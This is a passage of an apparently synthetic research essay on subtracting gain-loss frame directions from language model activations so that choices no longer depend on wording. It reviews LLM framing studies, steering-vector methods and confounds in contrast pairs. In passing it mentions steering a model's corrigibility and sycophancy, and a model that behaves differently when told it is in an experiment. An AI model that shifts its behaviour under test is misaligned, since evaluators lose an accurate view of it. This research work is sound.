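# Subtracting gain-loss frame directions from language model activations to make choices independent of description

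## The framing effect, steering vectors and the argument for combining them

The framing effect is a shift in choices caused by how a problem is worded when the options stay the same. The standard example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students in the United States and Canada read that an unusual disease threatened to kill 600 people, then chose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students saw the outcomes described as lives saved. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved"; under Program B, there is a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Another group of 155 saw the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die"; under Program D, there is a one-third probability that nobody dies and a two-thirds probability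 that all 600 do. Most of the first group (72%) chose the sure option, A, while most of the second (78%) chose the gamble, D.

The switch has no mathematical justification. Program B saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, as many as A saves for certain. Under Program D, 2/3 × 600 = 400 people die on average, as many as die for certain under C. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that the other 400 die, then A and C both leave 200 people alive, and B and D are the same lottery.

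Tversky and Kahneman explained the pattern with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which depends on the wording, and each further unit gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option, while losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

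Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can show the same pattern. One proposed remedy is to average the difference between the model's internal states under the two wordings and then subtract that average while the model runs, so that its choice no longer depends on the wording.

### Invariance, frame gap and risk level

Description invariance is the norm that a choice should not change when the same options are described in different but equivalent words. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) treats it as so basic to theories of rational choice that most of them assume it without stating it. The paper also names two mechanisms that would secure invariance, though people use neither spontaneously. A decision maker could translate every description into one standard form, called a canonical representation, before evaluating it, or could value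 options strictly by their expected outcomes, so that the wording would have no effect.

In what follows, the gain frame is the wording that states what people keep or save, and the loss frame is the wording that states what they lose. Two numbers then describe how a decision maker responds to such a pair:

- Frame gap = P(gamble | loss frame) − P(gamble | gain frame)
- Risk level = ½ × [P(gamble | loss frame) + P(gamble | gain frame)]

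For the students in the 1981 study, the frame gap is 78 − 28 = 50 percentage points, and the risk level is 53%. Invariance requires a gap of zero but doesn't constrain the risk level. Someone can satisfy it by always gambling, never gambling, or gambling half the time whatever the wording.

Researchers can also measure the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of gambling and the probability of not gambling. The students' gap is about 2.2 on that scale. Log-odds are useful when a decision maker almost always picks one option, because percentages near 0 or 100 can change very little even if the underlying influence of the wording is just as strong.

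### Gain-loss framing in language models

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement. In November 2026, the researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All six answered without first working through the problem in text; the researchers switched off that step for Gemini.

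Their four scenarios copy the structure of the disease problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people, a financial risk threatens a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option keeps a third for certain, while the gamble keeps everything or nothing. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of keeping everything, so the two options have the same expected outcome. The fund and wildfire scenarios give only a range of 10% to 50%, so the expected outcomes are equal only if the model treats the chance as 1 in 3. They gave each model each version 30 times per condition, each time in a new conversation, and randomised the position of the safe option. The analysis covers 11,519 choices.

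The experiment also varied how much a model could read before choosing. In some runs it saw only the scenario. In others it could also open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case". Each card had one line about each option. The table shows how often models chose the gamble under the original and mirrored wordings, calculated from the published shares of safe choices.

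| Model | Frame gap, no cards (points) | Risk level, no cards | Frame gap, four cards (points) | Risk level, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 31% | 4 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 20% | 6 | 3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 37% | 10 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17% | 7 | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 55% | 32 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 47% | 66 | 33% |

Without cards, every model gambled more under loss wording, as people do, by 27 to 79 points. With cards, the gap was smaller than the same model's no-card gap in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Few gaps came close to zero, and only GPT-4.1 at four cards and Qwen3 at two cards fell reliably within the 10-point threshold that Chandramouli and Gernand had set. Raising the limit from two cards to four sometimes widened the gap, by 8 points for Qwen3 and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini.

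The risk-level columns suggest that the smaller gaps may partly reflect less gambling overall. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but it also went from gambling in 31% of runs to 2%, and a model that rarely gambles in either frame cannot show a large gap. As Chandramouli and Gernand point out, most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, and models mostly opened "Worst case" and "Reliability", which restate its dangers. In their regression for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect of loss wording was about 2.1 in log-odds both with no cards and with four, even though the gap fell from 27 percentage points to 7. So the cards may have made some models more cautious without making them much less sensitive to the wording.

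These figures have other limitations. The no-card runs used a one-step prompt and the card runs used a two-step prompt, so some of the drop from zero to two cards may come from the change in prompt format. Paraphrasing a scenario within the same frame moved the no-card gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from a single scenario, the outbreak worded as deaths, which closely resembles the 1981 original. The original problem may have been in both models' training data, though the experiment did not test this.

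Models more recent than the six are still sensitive to gain and loss wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. They stated the same probability as either the chance of success or the chance of failure, and the model answered yes, no or uncertain. Changing the wording changed the answer in 33% of cases for GPT-5 (2025) and 23% for both Gemini 3 Flash (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), compared with 63% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain"; answers switched between yes and no in 0.6% of cases across the seven models. These percentages are not frame gaps in the sense above, because the models were not choosing between a sure option and a gamble.

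Models that reason at length before answering may be less sensitive to framing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models, mostly from 2025, choices between pairs of monetary prospects. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to the gain or loss frame, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive to it. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference. However, the result may not transfer to the disease problem. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent when its share of choices for a given prospect under gains equals one minus its share under losses, in other words when it switches. That would fit a design in which a chance of winning $100 becomes a chance of losing $100, which changes the problem and not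 just its description. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was insensitive in their test, changed its advice in 33% of cases in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

The size of a measured framing effect can depend heavily on whether a test records choices or probabilities. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) put the 1981 problem to Jev, a more specialised model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Loss wording reduced choices of the sure option only from 100% to 97%, but it raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points. In an edited version of the problem, loss wording instead lowered that probability by 11 points. Recording only choices would have missed most of the effect, and averaging over both versions would have hidden part of it.

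Wording other than gain-loss framing also affects choices. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that rewording a voting task raised the share choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8% across 82 models.

Rewriting prompts can already reduce the framing effect. When Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in their prompts, the share of changed answers in three models fell from 34% to 7%, about the same as when a prompt was simply repeated. Their method applies the canonical representation from the 1986 report to prompts. Steering aims for a similar result by changing the model's activations, however the prompt is worded.

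### Steering by difference of means

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector of thousands of numbers called activations. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the residual stream at layer *l* as the vector that the *l*-th block of the network passes to the next. These vectors must contain, at one token or another, everything the model has computed about the text by that point and will use later.

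Steering means changing a model's activations while it produces its answer, usually by adding or subtracting a fixed vector. The weights set during training stay the same. To find a suitable vector, researchers use pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature under study, called contrast pairs.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed the version of the method on which the proposal for framing draws. They worked with chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 2 family. Each contrast pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one letter matching a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the other matching its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter and averaged the difference:

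v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(questionᵢ, matching answerᵢ) − a(questionᵢ, opposite answerᵢ)]

Here a( ) stands for the activation at the chosen layer and n for the number of pairs. Since both members of a pair contain the same question, its contribution should largely cancel, and averaging over hundreds of pairs should reduce the remaining noise. During inference, the researchers added a positive or negative multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

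Adding or subtracting the vectors changed the models' answers to held-out questions. For corrigibility, a willingness to let people change or correct the system, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. For sycophancy, subtraction lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56, but addition also lowered it slightly, to 0.60. Large multipliers made the models' free text worse. Llama 2 is long out of date, but *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) still describes averaging the differences between paired inputs as a common way to build steering vectors.

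For framing, the contrast pair is a decision problem in loss wording and the same problem in gain wording. One difference from the Llama 2 work deserves notice at the start: there the two prompts shared a question and differed in the answer, whereas here they differ in the question and contain no answer at all. The frame direction is the average activation under loss wording minus the average under gain wording, at a given layer and token position:

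d = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(loss promptᵢ) − h(gain promptᵢ)]

where h( ) is the residual stream at that layer and token. There are two main ways to take this direction out. Uniform subtraction replaces h by h − αd for every prompt, whatever its frame, with the same strength α each time. Projection removes from each activation its own component along the direction. If u is d scaled to length one, the new activation is h − (h·u)u, and a researcher who prefers some common value c to zero can add cu to every prompt.

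A risk direction is meant to make a model more or less willing to gamble regardless of the frame, whereas the frame direction should change the frame gap. Researchers might obtain a risk direction by contrasting prompts that end in the gamble with prompts that end in the sure option.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for subtracting frame directions combines these two lines of work. If the wording of a problem adds a separable component to the activations, and affects the model's choice through that component, then subtracting it should make the choice depend only on outcomes and probabilities, without changing the model's risk preference. This conclusion requires five premises.

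1. **The two wordings pose the same problem.** Each loss prompt offers the same options as its gain partner, with the same outcomes and the same probabilities. This is what makes a frame gap an inconsistency. If the prompts described different prospects, a model might be right to answer them differently.

2. **Their averaged activation difference isolates the wording.** The partners share a topic, a set of numbers and a pair of options, and all of that cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. Peculiarities of single pairs wash out in the average. What remains in d is the frame.

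3. **Removing it brings the two choices together.** Once the intervention is in place, the probability of gambling under loss wording equals the probability under gain wording, or comes close to it. This has to hold for new problems as well as for the pairs that supplied d.

4. **Removal leaves the attitude to risk unchanged.** The model becomes neither bolder nor more cautious overall. Taking the students of 1981 as an illustration, and the risk level as the measure, the shares of 28% and 78% would meet near 53%. Meeting at 0% or at 100% would also close the gap, but by way of a new attitude to risk.

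5. **The model's choice in fact depends on that direction.** A researcher may be able to tell from an activation which wording the model has read, even if nothing in the later layers uses that information to choose. The argument requires that the frame act on the choice through d, so that an intervention on d reaches the cause of the gap.

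## When two descriptions pose the same problem

The first premise holds for the 1981 disease problem only if readers fill in missing numbers. The gain frame gives the number of people saved but not the number who die, and the loss frame does the reverse. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, uses the term "proof by arithmetic" for the usual defence of the problem, which is that Programs A and C must be the same because 600 minus 200 is 400. This follows only if readers take the numbers as exact, and neither option includes the word "exactly".

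### The "at least" reading

In ordinary English, a number with no qualifier often means "at least" that number. Someone who needs $20 for a taxi and hears a friend say "I have $20" won't feel misled if the friend has $50. If readers take the numbers in the disease problem the same way, Program A saves between 200 and 600 people. Under Program C, between 400 and 600 people die, so it saves between 0 and 200. The gamble saves 200 on average in both frames. On this reading, A is at least as good as the gamble and C is at best equal to it, so someone who picks the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording is not being inconsistent.

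Many people seem to read the numbers as minimums. In an experiment Mandel published in 2014, participants made a choice much like the original, involving 600 people in a war-torn region, and then explained what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Of the participants, 64% had read the number as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Loss wording shifted choices only among those who had read the number in the sure option as a minimum. However, participants reported their reading after choosing, so some may have fitted it to their choice.

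Even if readers take the numbers as exact, the two descriptions pose the same problem only under two further assumptions listed by Fisher (2017). Readers must assume that all 600 people will die if nobody acts, other things equal, and that nobody can be saved except through the programmes. A reader who thinks some patients may recover on their own has a reason to prefer A to C.

Tests that add the word "exactly" to rule out the "at least" reading have given mixed results. In Mandel's data, the gap between frames in the share choosing the sure option fell from 32 points under the original wording (58% against 26%) to 16 points with "exactly" added (59% against 43%). With about 38 people per condition, that drop could easily be chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong framing effect. So in people, the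 "at least" reading probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, "exactly 200 people will be saved" still doesn't mention the other 400 people, and a stricter test has to mention them.

### Eighteen descriptions and 81 pairings

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, systematically varied which parts of each option were described. A description of the sure option can give its good part (200 saved), its bad part (400 not saved) or both. The gamble can be described in the same three ways, which makes nine combinations in each frame and 18 in total. Pairing each gain version with each loss version gives 81 ways to measure a framing effect. Nine of these pairs are matched, meaning that both frames mention the same parts of each option. The classic problem is mismatched because its sure option is described only by its good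 part under gain wording and only by its bad part under loss wording. Its gamble is described completely in both frames.

DeKay and Dou gave these versions to 906 people online and 521 students. The framing effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on the pairing. But a considerable effect remained when they combined all the versions in a balanced design, so mismatched descriptions explain only part of the framing effect.

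The most important comparison for contrast pairs is the one in which both options are complete in both frames. The 2024 study had only 97 participants in that comparison and always listed the sure option first. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults, 477 of them in the complete comparison, and randomised the order of the options. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often they chose the gamble under four of the pairings, averaged over the four scenarios. For brevity, it words the options in terms of 600 lives.

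| Gain wording | Loss wording | Gamble chosen, gain | Gamble chosen, loss | Frame gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure: 200 saved. Gamble: complete | Sure: 400 die. Gamble: complete | 24% | 48% | 24 |
| Sure: complete. Gamble: complete | Sure: complete. Gamble: complete | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Sure: 200 saved. Gamble: 2/3 chance none saved | Sure: 400 die. Gamble: 1/3 chance none die | 11% | 82% | 71 |
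| Sure: 400 not saved. Gamble: 1/3 chance 600 saved | Sure: 200 do not die. Gamble: 2/3 chance 600 die | 62% | 21% | −41 |

The first row is the classic problem. In the last two rows, the numbers behind the options stay the same, but changing which parts are mentioned moves the gap from 71 points to minus 41. A frame direction built from pairs like these would mostly measure which facts the prompt left out.

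The second row is better evidence of a true framing effect, because a gap of 10 points remains when both versions include everyone's outcome. In log-odds, this gap is about half the size of the standard effect, as DeKay and Dou also reported in a poster on all three samples. Earlier studies, including Mandel's, mostly found no effect with complete options, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in that comparison.

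DeKay and Dou's preferred model explains much of the pattern by scoring each option's description. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. The gamble's score minus the sure option's score predicts how attractive the gamble is. In the classic problem, that difference is 0 − 1 = −1 under gain wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 under loss wording. When both options are described completely, the difference is 0 in both frames, so the model predicts no gap, but DeKay found a gap of 10 points.

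DeKay suggests that the leftover gap comes from negation. "400 people will not be saved" may sound milder than "no people will be saved", because the first leaves room for survivors. In the complete versions, the milder phrase describes the sure option and the harsher one describes the gamble, which favours the sure option under gain wording. Loss wording favours the gamble, because "200 people will not die" may sound less positive than "no people will die". When DeKay adjusted the model so that negated phrases could count as less extreme, the leftover effect of the frame became small and statistically insignificant. He had not preregistered this version, though it also performed well on the two samples from 2024. If he is right, two complete descriptions can still differ in where "not" falls, and a frame direction would pick up that difference too.

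### What a choice of wording conveys

Even when two descriptions include every outcome, their wording may carry information about the speaker. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if, in addition, a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Sher and McKenzie argue that only information equivalence requires a rational listener to respond to both descriptions in the same way.

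The argument is an application of Bayes' theorem. Suppose a speaker must use wording A or wording B, and is more likely to use A when some condition C holds than when it doesn't:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Hearing A then raises the probability of C and hearing B lowers it, so P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"). If C matters to the decision, the two wordings should sometimes lead to different decisions.

Speakers choose their wording in this informative way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a weighted six-sided die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. People tend to mention whichever outcome occurred more often than they expected. A doctor who quotes a treatment's mortality rate instead of its survival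 rate may be hinting that the mortality is unusually high.

It is less clear whether this carries over to choices between a sure option and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie gave participants complete descriptions of the two disease programmes, asked which one they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a listener initially thinks either preference is equally likely, hearing "saved" raises the probability that the speaker favours the sure option to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%. Hearing "die" lowers it to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%. So the wording can act as an implicit recommendation. But the experiment was preliminary, and most participants described the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die", which the classic problem does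 not do. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leaked information matters in risky-choice framing.

This argument is weaker when a prompt states every outcome. A patient who hears of 20% mortality may not know whether that is high, so a hint about what is typical is useful. A reader who knows that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die doesn't need that hint. The wording can then reveal only the speaker's preference, which is a reason to reverse a choice only if the speaker knows something relevant that the prompt omits, or if the reader wants to do what the speaker would like. A model that changes its answer to match the user's preference is deferring to the user rather than reasoning well about the options, and that deference may be a separate fault.

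The reply is weaker when the options are nearly tied, as they are whenever their expected outcomes are equal, because a small amount of deference can then decide the choice. The setting also affects how much can be inferred from a wording. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were competing, speakers stopped choosing frames by reference point and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from them. A researcher could rule out the recommendation by telling the model that the wording was picked at random, but this would also tell the model that it was in an experiment, which can itself have a large effect.

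The argument against steering is stronger outside the laboratory. Uniform subtraction would apply to every prompt, including the doctor's remark about mortality, where the wording may be evidence the model should use.

### Real gains and losses

Winning $3,000 and losing $3,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. Someone who starts with $10,000 ends with $13,000 in the first case and $7,000 in the second. Many people choose cautiously among possible winnings but gamble to avoid losses, which psychologists call the reflection effect. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* uses the term only for real gains and losses. A person who shows the effect may break other norms of rational choice, but description invariance does not apply because the outcomes differ.

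Changing how an outcome is described is easily confused with changing the outcome, since both comparisons involve the words "gain" and "loss". Pairs that change the prospects, as those of Ge and colleagues appear to do, would be unsuitable for building a frame direction. The difference between their activations would include whether the model stands to become richer or poorer, and subtracting it could leave the model less able to tell a prize from a debt. A sound remedy must make the model choose the same way whether a prompt is worded as keeping $7,000 of $10,000 or losing $3,000 of it, while preserving its full response to the difference between ending with $7,000 and ending with $13,000. Gambles with real losses are therefore useful for testing any steered model.

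A person who receives $6,000 and then loses $3,000 ends up with the same amount as a person who starts with nothing and wins $3,000. These two stories are equivalent only if the final amount is all that matters, and some people would reasonably disagree that it is. A safer pair of prompts keeps the starting amount and the events the same and changes only the words for the result.

### Problems that a model may recognise

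The training data of language models includes many accounts of the framing effect and its expected result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this exposure matters. He gave framing problems to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and varied two factors. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the same problem as a routine task, and the scenario was either the textbook disease problem or a new one with the same structure about an invented logistics failure.

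The model showed almost no framing effect when the prompt didn't name the experiment, with a frame gap of 2.0 points on the textbook problem and 1.9 on the new one. The gaps rose to 61.9 and 78.7 points when the prompt named it. In that case, the model took the sure option on the textbook problem 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording.

The larger gap on new content suggests that the model wasn't just repeating the published percentages. As Bose notes, it may instead have learned the general script of a framing experiment and followed it when told that it was in one. Naming the wrong experiment and seeing which behaviour appears would help test this, but he didn't run that control. He also used only one scenario for each type of content, and the framing results come from one model at one sampling temperature. A sentence in the prompt describing the model as sceptical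 and independent-minded reversed the effect in the named conditions, to minus 32 points on the textbook problem and minus 46 on the new one.

The near-zero gaps may also make the model look less sensitive to wording than it was. Without the name, it chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, which left little room for a gap. Bose recorded only choices, so his data can't rule out a hidden shift in probabilities like the one Imperatrice and colleagues found in Jev.

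These results make textbook problems a poor source of contrast pairs. A model that recognises the experiment may also represent how participants are supposed to respond, by playing safe under gain wording and gambling under loss wording. That expectation differs between the two prompts, so it would remain after the subtraction and become part of the frame direction. Removing that direction might only stop the model from reproducing a famous result, without changing how it handles a budget or an insurance claim. Bose's results don't show that this happens from the text alone, since the unnamed textbook problem produced almost no gap. But GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Jev all responded differently to the original problem, or a close copy of it, than to other scenarios, which is enough reason to avoid it.

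### A fully specified pair in money

The pair below applies these lessons. Both prompts begin with "Your account holds $8,400. You must choose one of two plans today. Nothing except the plan you choose can change how much of this money you have tomorrow." The third column gives a neutral version without "kept" or "lost".

| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, certain | Kept: exactly $2,100. Not kept: exactly $6,300. | Not lost: exactly $2,100. Lost: exactly $6,300. | Balance tomorrow: exactly $2,100. |
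| Plan B, 1 chance in 4 | Kept: exactly $8,400. Not kept: exactly $0. | Not lost: exactly $8,400. Lost: exactly $0. | Balance tomorrow: exactly $8,400. |
| Plan B, 3 chances in 4 | Kept: exactly $0. Not kept: exactly $8,400. | Not lost: exactly $0. Lost: exactly $8,400. | Balance tomorrow: exactly $0. |

Plan B leaves 1/4 × $8,400 = $2,100 on average, the same as Plan A. The gain and loss versions contain the same numbers in the same order. They differ only in that "kept" becomes "not lost" and "not kept" becomes "lost". Matching the versions this closely makes the wording stilted, and the frame gap may be smaller than in the classic problem. If it is, part of the classic gap probably came from missing information.

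A set of such pairs should meet five conditions:

- The outcomes are complete. Every option accounts for all the money in every outcome, and the shared opening rules out other sources of gain or loss. Researchers can check the model's reading by asking how much money remains under each plan, much as Mandel asked people about "200", and drop any pair for which the answers differ between frames.

- Negations balance. Here every outcome contains one plain phrase and one with "not", in both frames and for both plans. The "not" still falls on the bad amount under gain wording and on the good amount under loss wording. A few extra pairs that contrast "kept" with "lost" and contain no negation would show whether the direction depends on that.

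- Option order varies equally in both frames. Jev chose the gamble in 15 of 250 responses to the original problem under loss wording when the gamble came first, and in none when it came second. If the gamble were always Plan B, a frame direction could also include a tendency to answer "B".

- The content is new and varied. Researchers should write many scenarios with different amounts and odds, without naming the effect or copying a published problem. That includes this one, which future models may have read.

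- Each pair has a neutral version. It shows whether a gap arises because gain wording makes the model more cautious, because loss wording makes it bolder, or both, and it gives a natural reference for what the model would choose without either frame.

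## What the difference between gain and loss activations contains

The second premise is that the averaged difference between the activations for paired prompts isolates the frame. Careful pairs, such as the two versions of the $8,400 account problem, make this more plausible, but subtracting one activation from the other removes only what the two have in common. Any other consistent difference between the prompts stays in the frame direction, so researchers who subtract that direction from a model's activations subtract that difference too.

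### The extraction recipe

Steering studies vary in detail, but for framing the procedure would have six steps:

1. Divide the problems into three sets, for building the direction, choosing the settings and running the final test. All versions of one scenario go in the same set, so that the test uses new content.

2. Run the loss and gain versions of each problem through the model separately, and record the residual stream at one layer and one token. The model doesn't have to answer. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun read layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Other researchers read later layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network.

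3. Subtract the gain activation from the loss activation in each pair.

4. Average the differences over all pairs. An early method called Activation Addition used a single pair, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, which leaves that pair's peculiarities in the vector. Another variant replaces the average with the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most.

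5. Set the scale. Subtracting the frame direction once moves the average loss activation exactly onto the average gain activation. Researchers can also shrink the vector to length one and multiply it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, as in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which makes strengths easier to compare across layers.

6. Freeze the direction, layer, token and strength, then test them on the held-out pairs. Random vectors of the same length serve as a comparison, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers.

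Steering strength needs a limit. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the summaries that 13 models wrote, and strengths above 2 led to invented facts and then to repetitive text.

The number of pairs is a smaller problem. Braun compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For most of his 36 datasets, a vector built from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500. But adding pairs doesn't remove a consistent flaw in the prompts, so a stable vector can still be the wrong one.

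The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the partners would not change the frame direction. However, researchers need to keep the partners together to check whether the individual differences are similar across pairs.

### The parts of one difference

For a single pair, the difference can be written roughly as a sum:

h(loss prompt) − h(gain prompt) ≈ frame + vocabulary + negation + upcoming answer + problem content

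Here "frame" means the model's representation of the outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, which is the part the argument needs. Treating the difference as a sum of parts is a simplification, because the parts can interact inside the network and no method measures each one separately. The sum still helps predict which parts remain after averaging. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns more generally that contrast prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words and answer format, so the resulting direction may encode those differences instead of the intended concept.

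Problem content is the easiest part to remove. Subtraction mostly cancels the topic and leaves only its interaction with the wording, such as whatever is specific to losing hectares of forest. If this remainder is as likely to point one way as the other, averaging over n pairs shrinks it by a factor of √n, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth of it. It won't shrink if every problem is about money, because the features of losing money are then the same in every pair. Using problems on a wide range of topics controls for this.

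Vocabulary is harder to control for, because a frame consists of words. "Lost" has unpleasant associations in almost any sentence, even one that involves no decision. A direction that captured only those associations would distinguish gain prompts from loss prompts perfectly. Researchers can balance the words by adding irrelevant background sentences, such as "The office kept its old printer" in loss prompts and "The office lost its old printer" in gain prompts. With enough of these, "kept" and "lost" appear equally often in both versions, and the main remaining difference is which word describes the plans' outcomes.

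Some evidence suggests that related properties are hard to separate. In one model that Braun and colleagues tested, a toxicity vector also made summaries more negative in tone, though a sentiment vector didn't make them noticeably more toxic. A frame direction might likewise include a general negative tone, and subtracting it could then make a model describe a real loss too cheerfully.

Gain and loss activations differ partly because "not" appears in different places. In the account problem, the last phrase in the model's input is "Not kept: exactly $8,400" under gain wording and "Lost: exactly $8,400" under loss wording. An activation recorded there could mostly reflect whether that phrase was negated. Reversing the order of the two phrases within each outcome changes the endings to "Kept: exactly $0" and "Not lost: exactly $0". If half the pairs use each order, the final phrase contains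 "not" equally often in both frames. This balances only the nearest negation, so the extra pairs without any "not" are still needed.

The most troublesome component of the difference is the model's upcoming answer, because the framing effect itself produces it. Without information cards, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option in 84% of Chandramouli and Gernand's runs under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. If a researcher paired those runs, the model would be about to give opposite answers in at least 79% of the pairs. The average difference just before the answer would include a large component for "about to choose the gamble". Subtracting that component would push the model towards the sure option whatever the wording, much as subtracting a risk direction would.

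The upcoming answer includes both the letter the model is about to write and the option that letter stands for. Randomising the order of the options removes the letter from the difference, since the gamble is then "A" as often as "B", but it doesn't remove the leaning towards the gamble. To remove that too, researchers could build the direction only from pairs in which the model gives the same answer in both frames. At most 21% of Maverick's pairs would qualify, and they would be the ones in which the wording had the least effect on the choice. If the direction from those pairs closely resembles the direction from all pairs, the upcoming answer probably contributes little.

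### A test that separates letters from meanings

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* how much of a steering vector's effect can come from answer letters. Their main experiment used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they built vectors from pairs with different labels, using the activations at the last token before the answer. Every prompt used to build the vectors listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

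They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it acts on meaning, but should keep favouring C if it acts on letters. The table gives the average shift in log-odds under each interpretation, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift following the original letters | Shift following the meanings |
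|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering looks like a clear success, but the results in that row fit both explanations. When the letters change meaning, the shift that follows the letters averages about 3.4, and the shift that follows the meanings about 0.3. In a further test, Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The vectors' effects followed a symbol's original place in its sequence (first for A, X or 1) more than its row on the screen, although they were weaker with the new symbols.

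Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues calculated which changes in the activation would most alter the model's preference between letters, and split each vector into a component along those directions and a remainder. The component made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. The remainder didn't steer by meaning any better than the full vector, so removing the letter component would not have left a strong vector for social norms.

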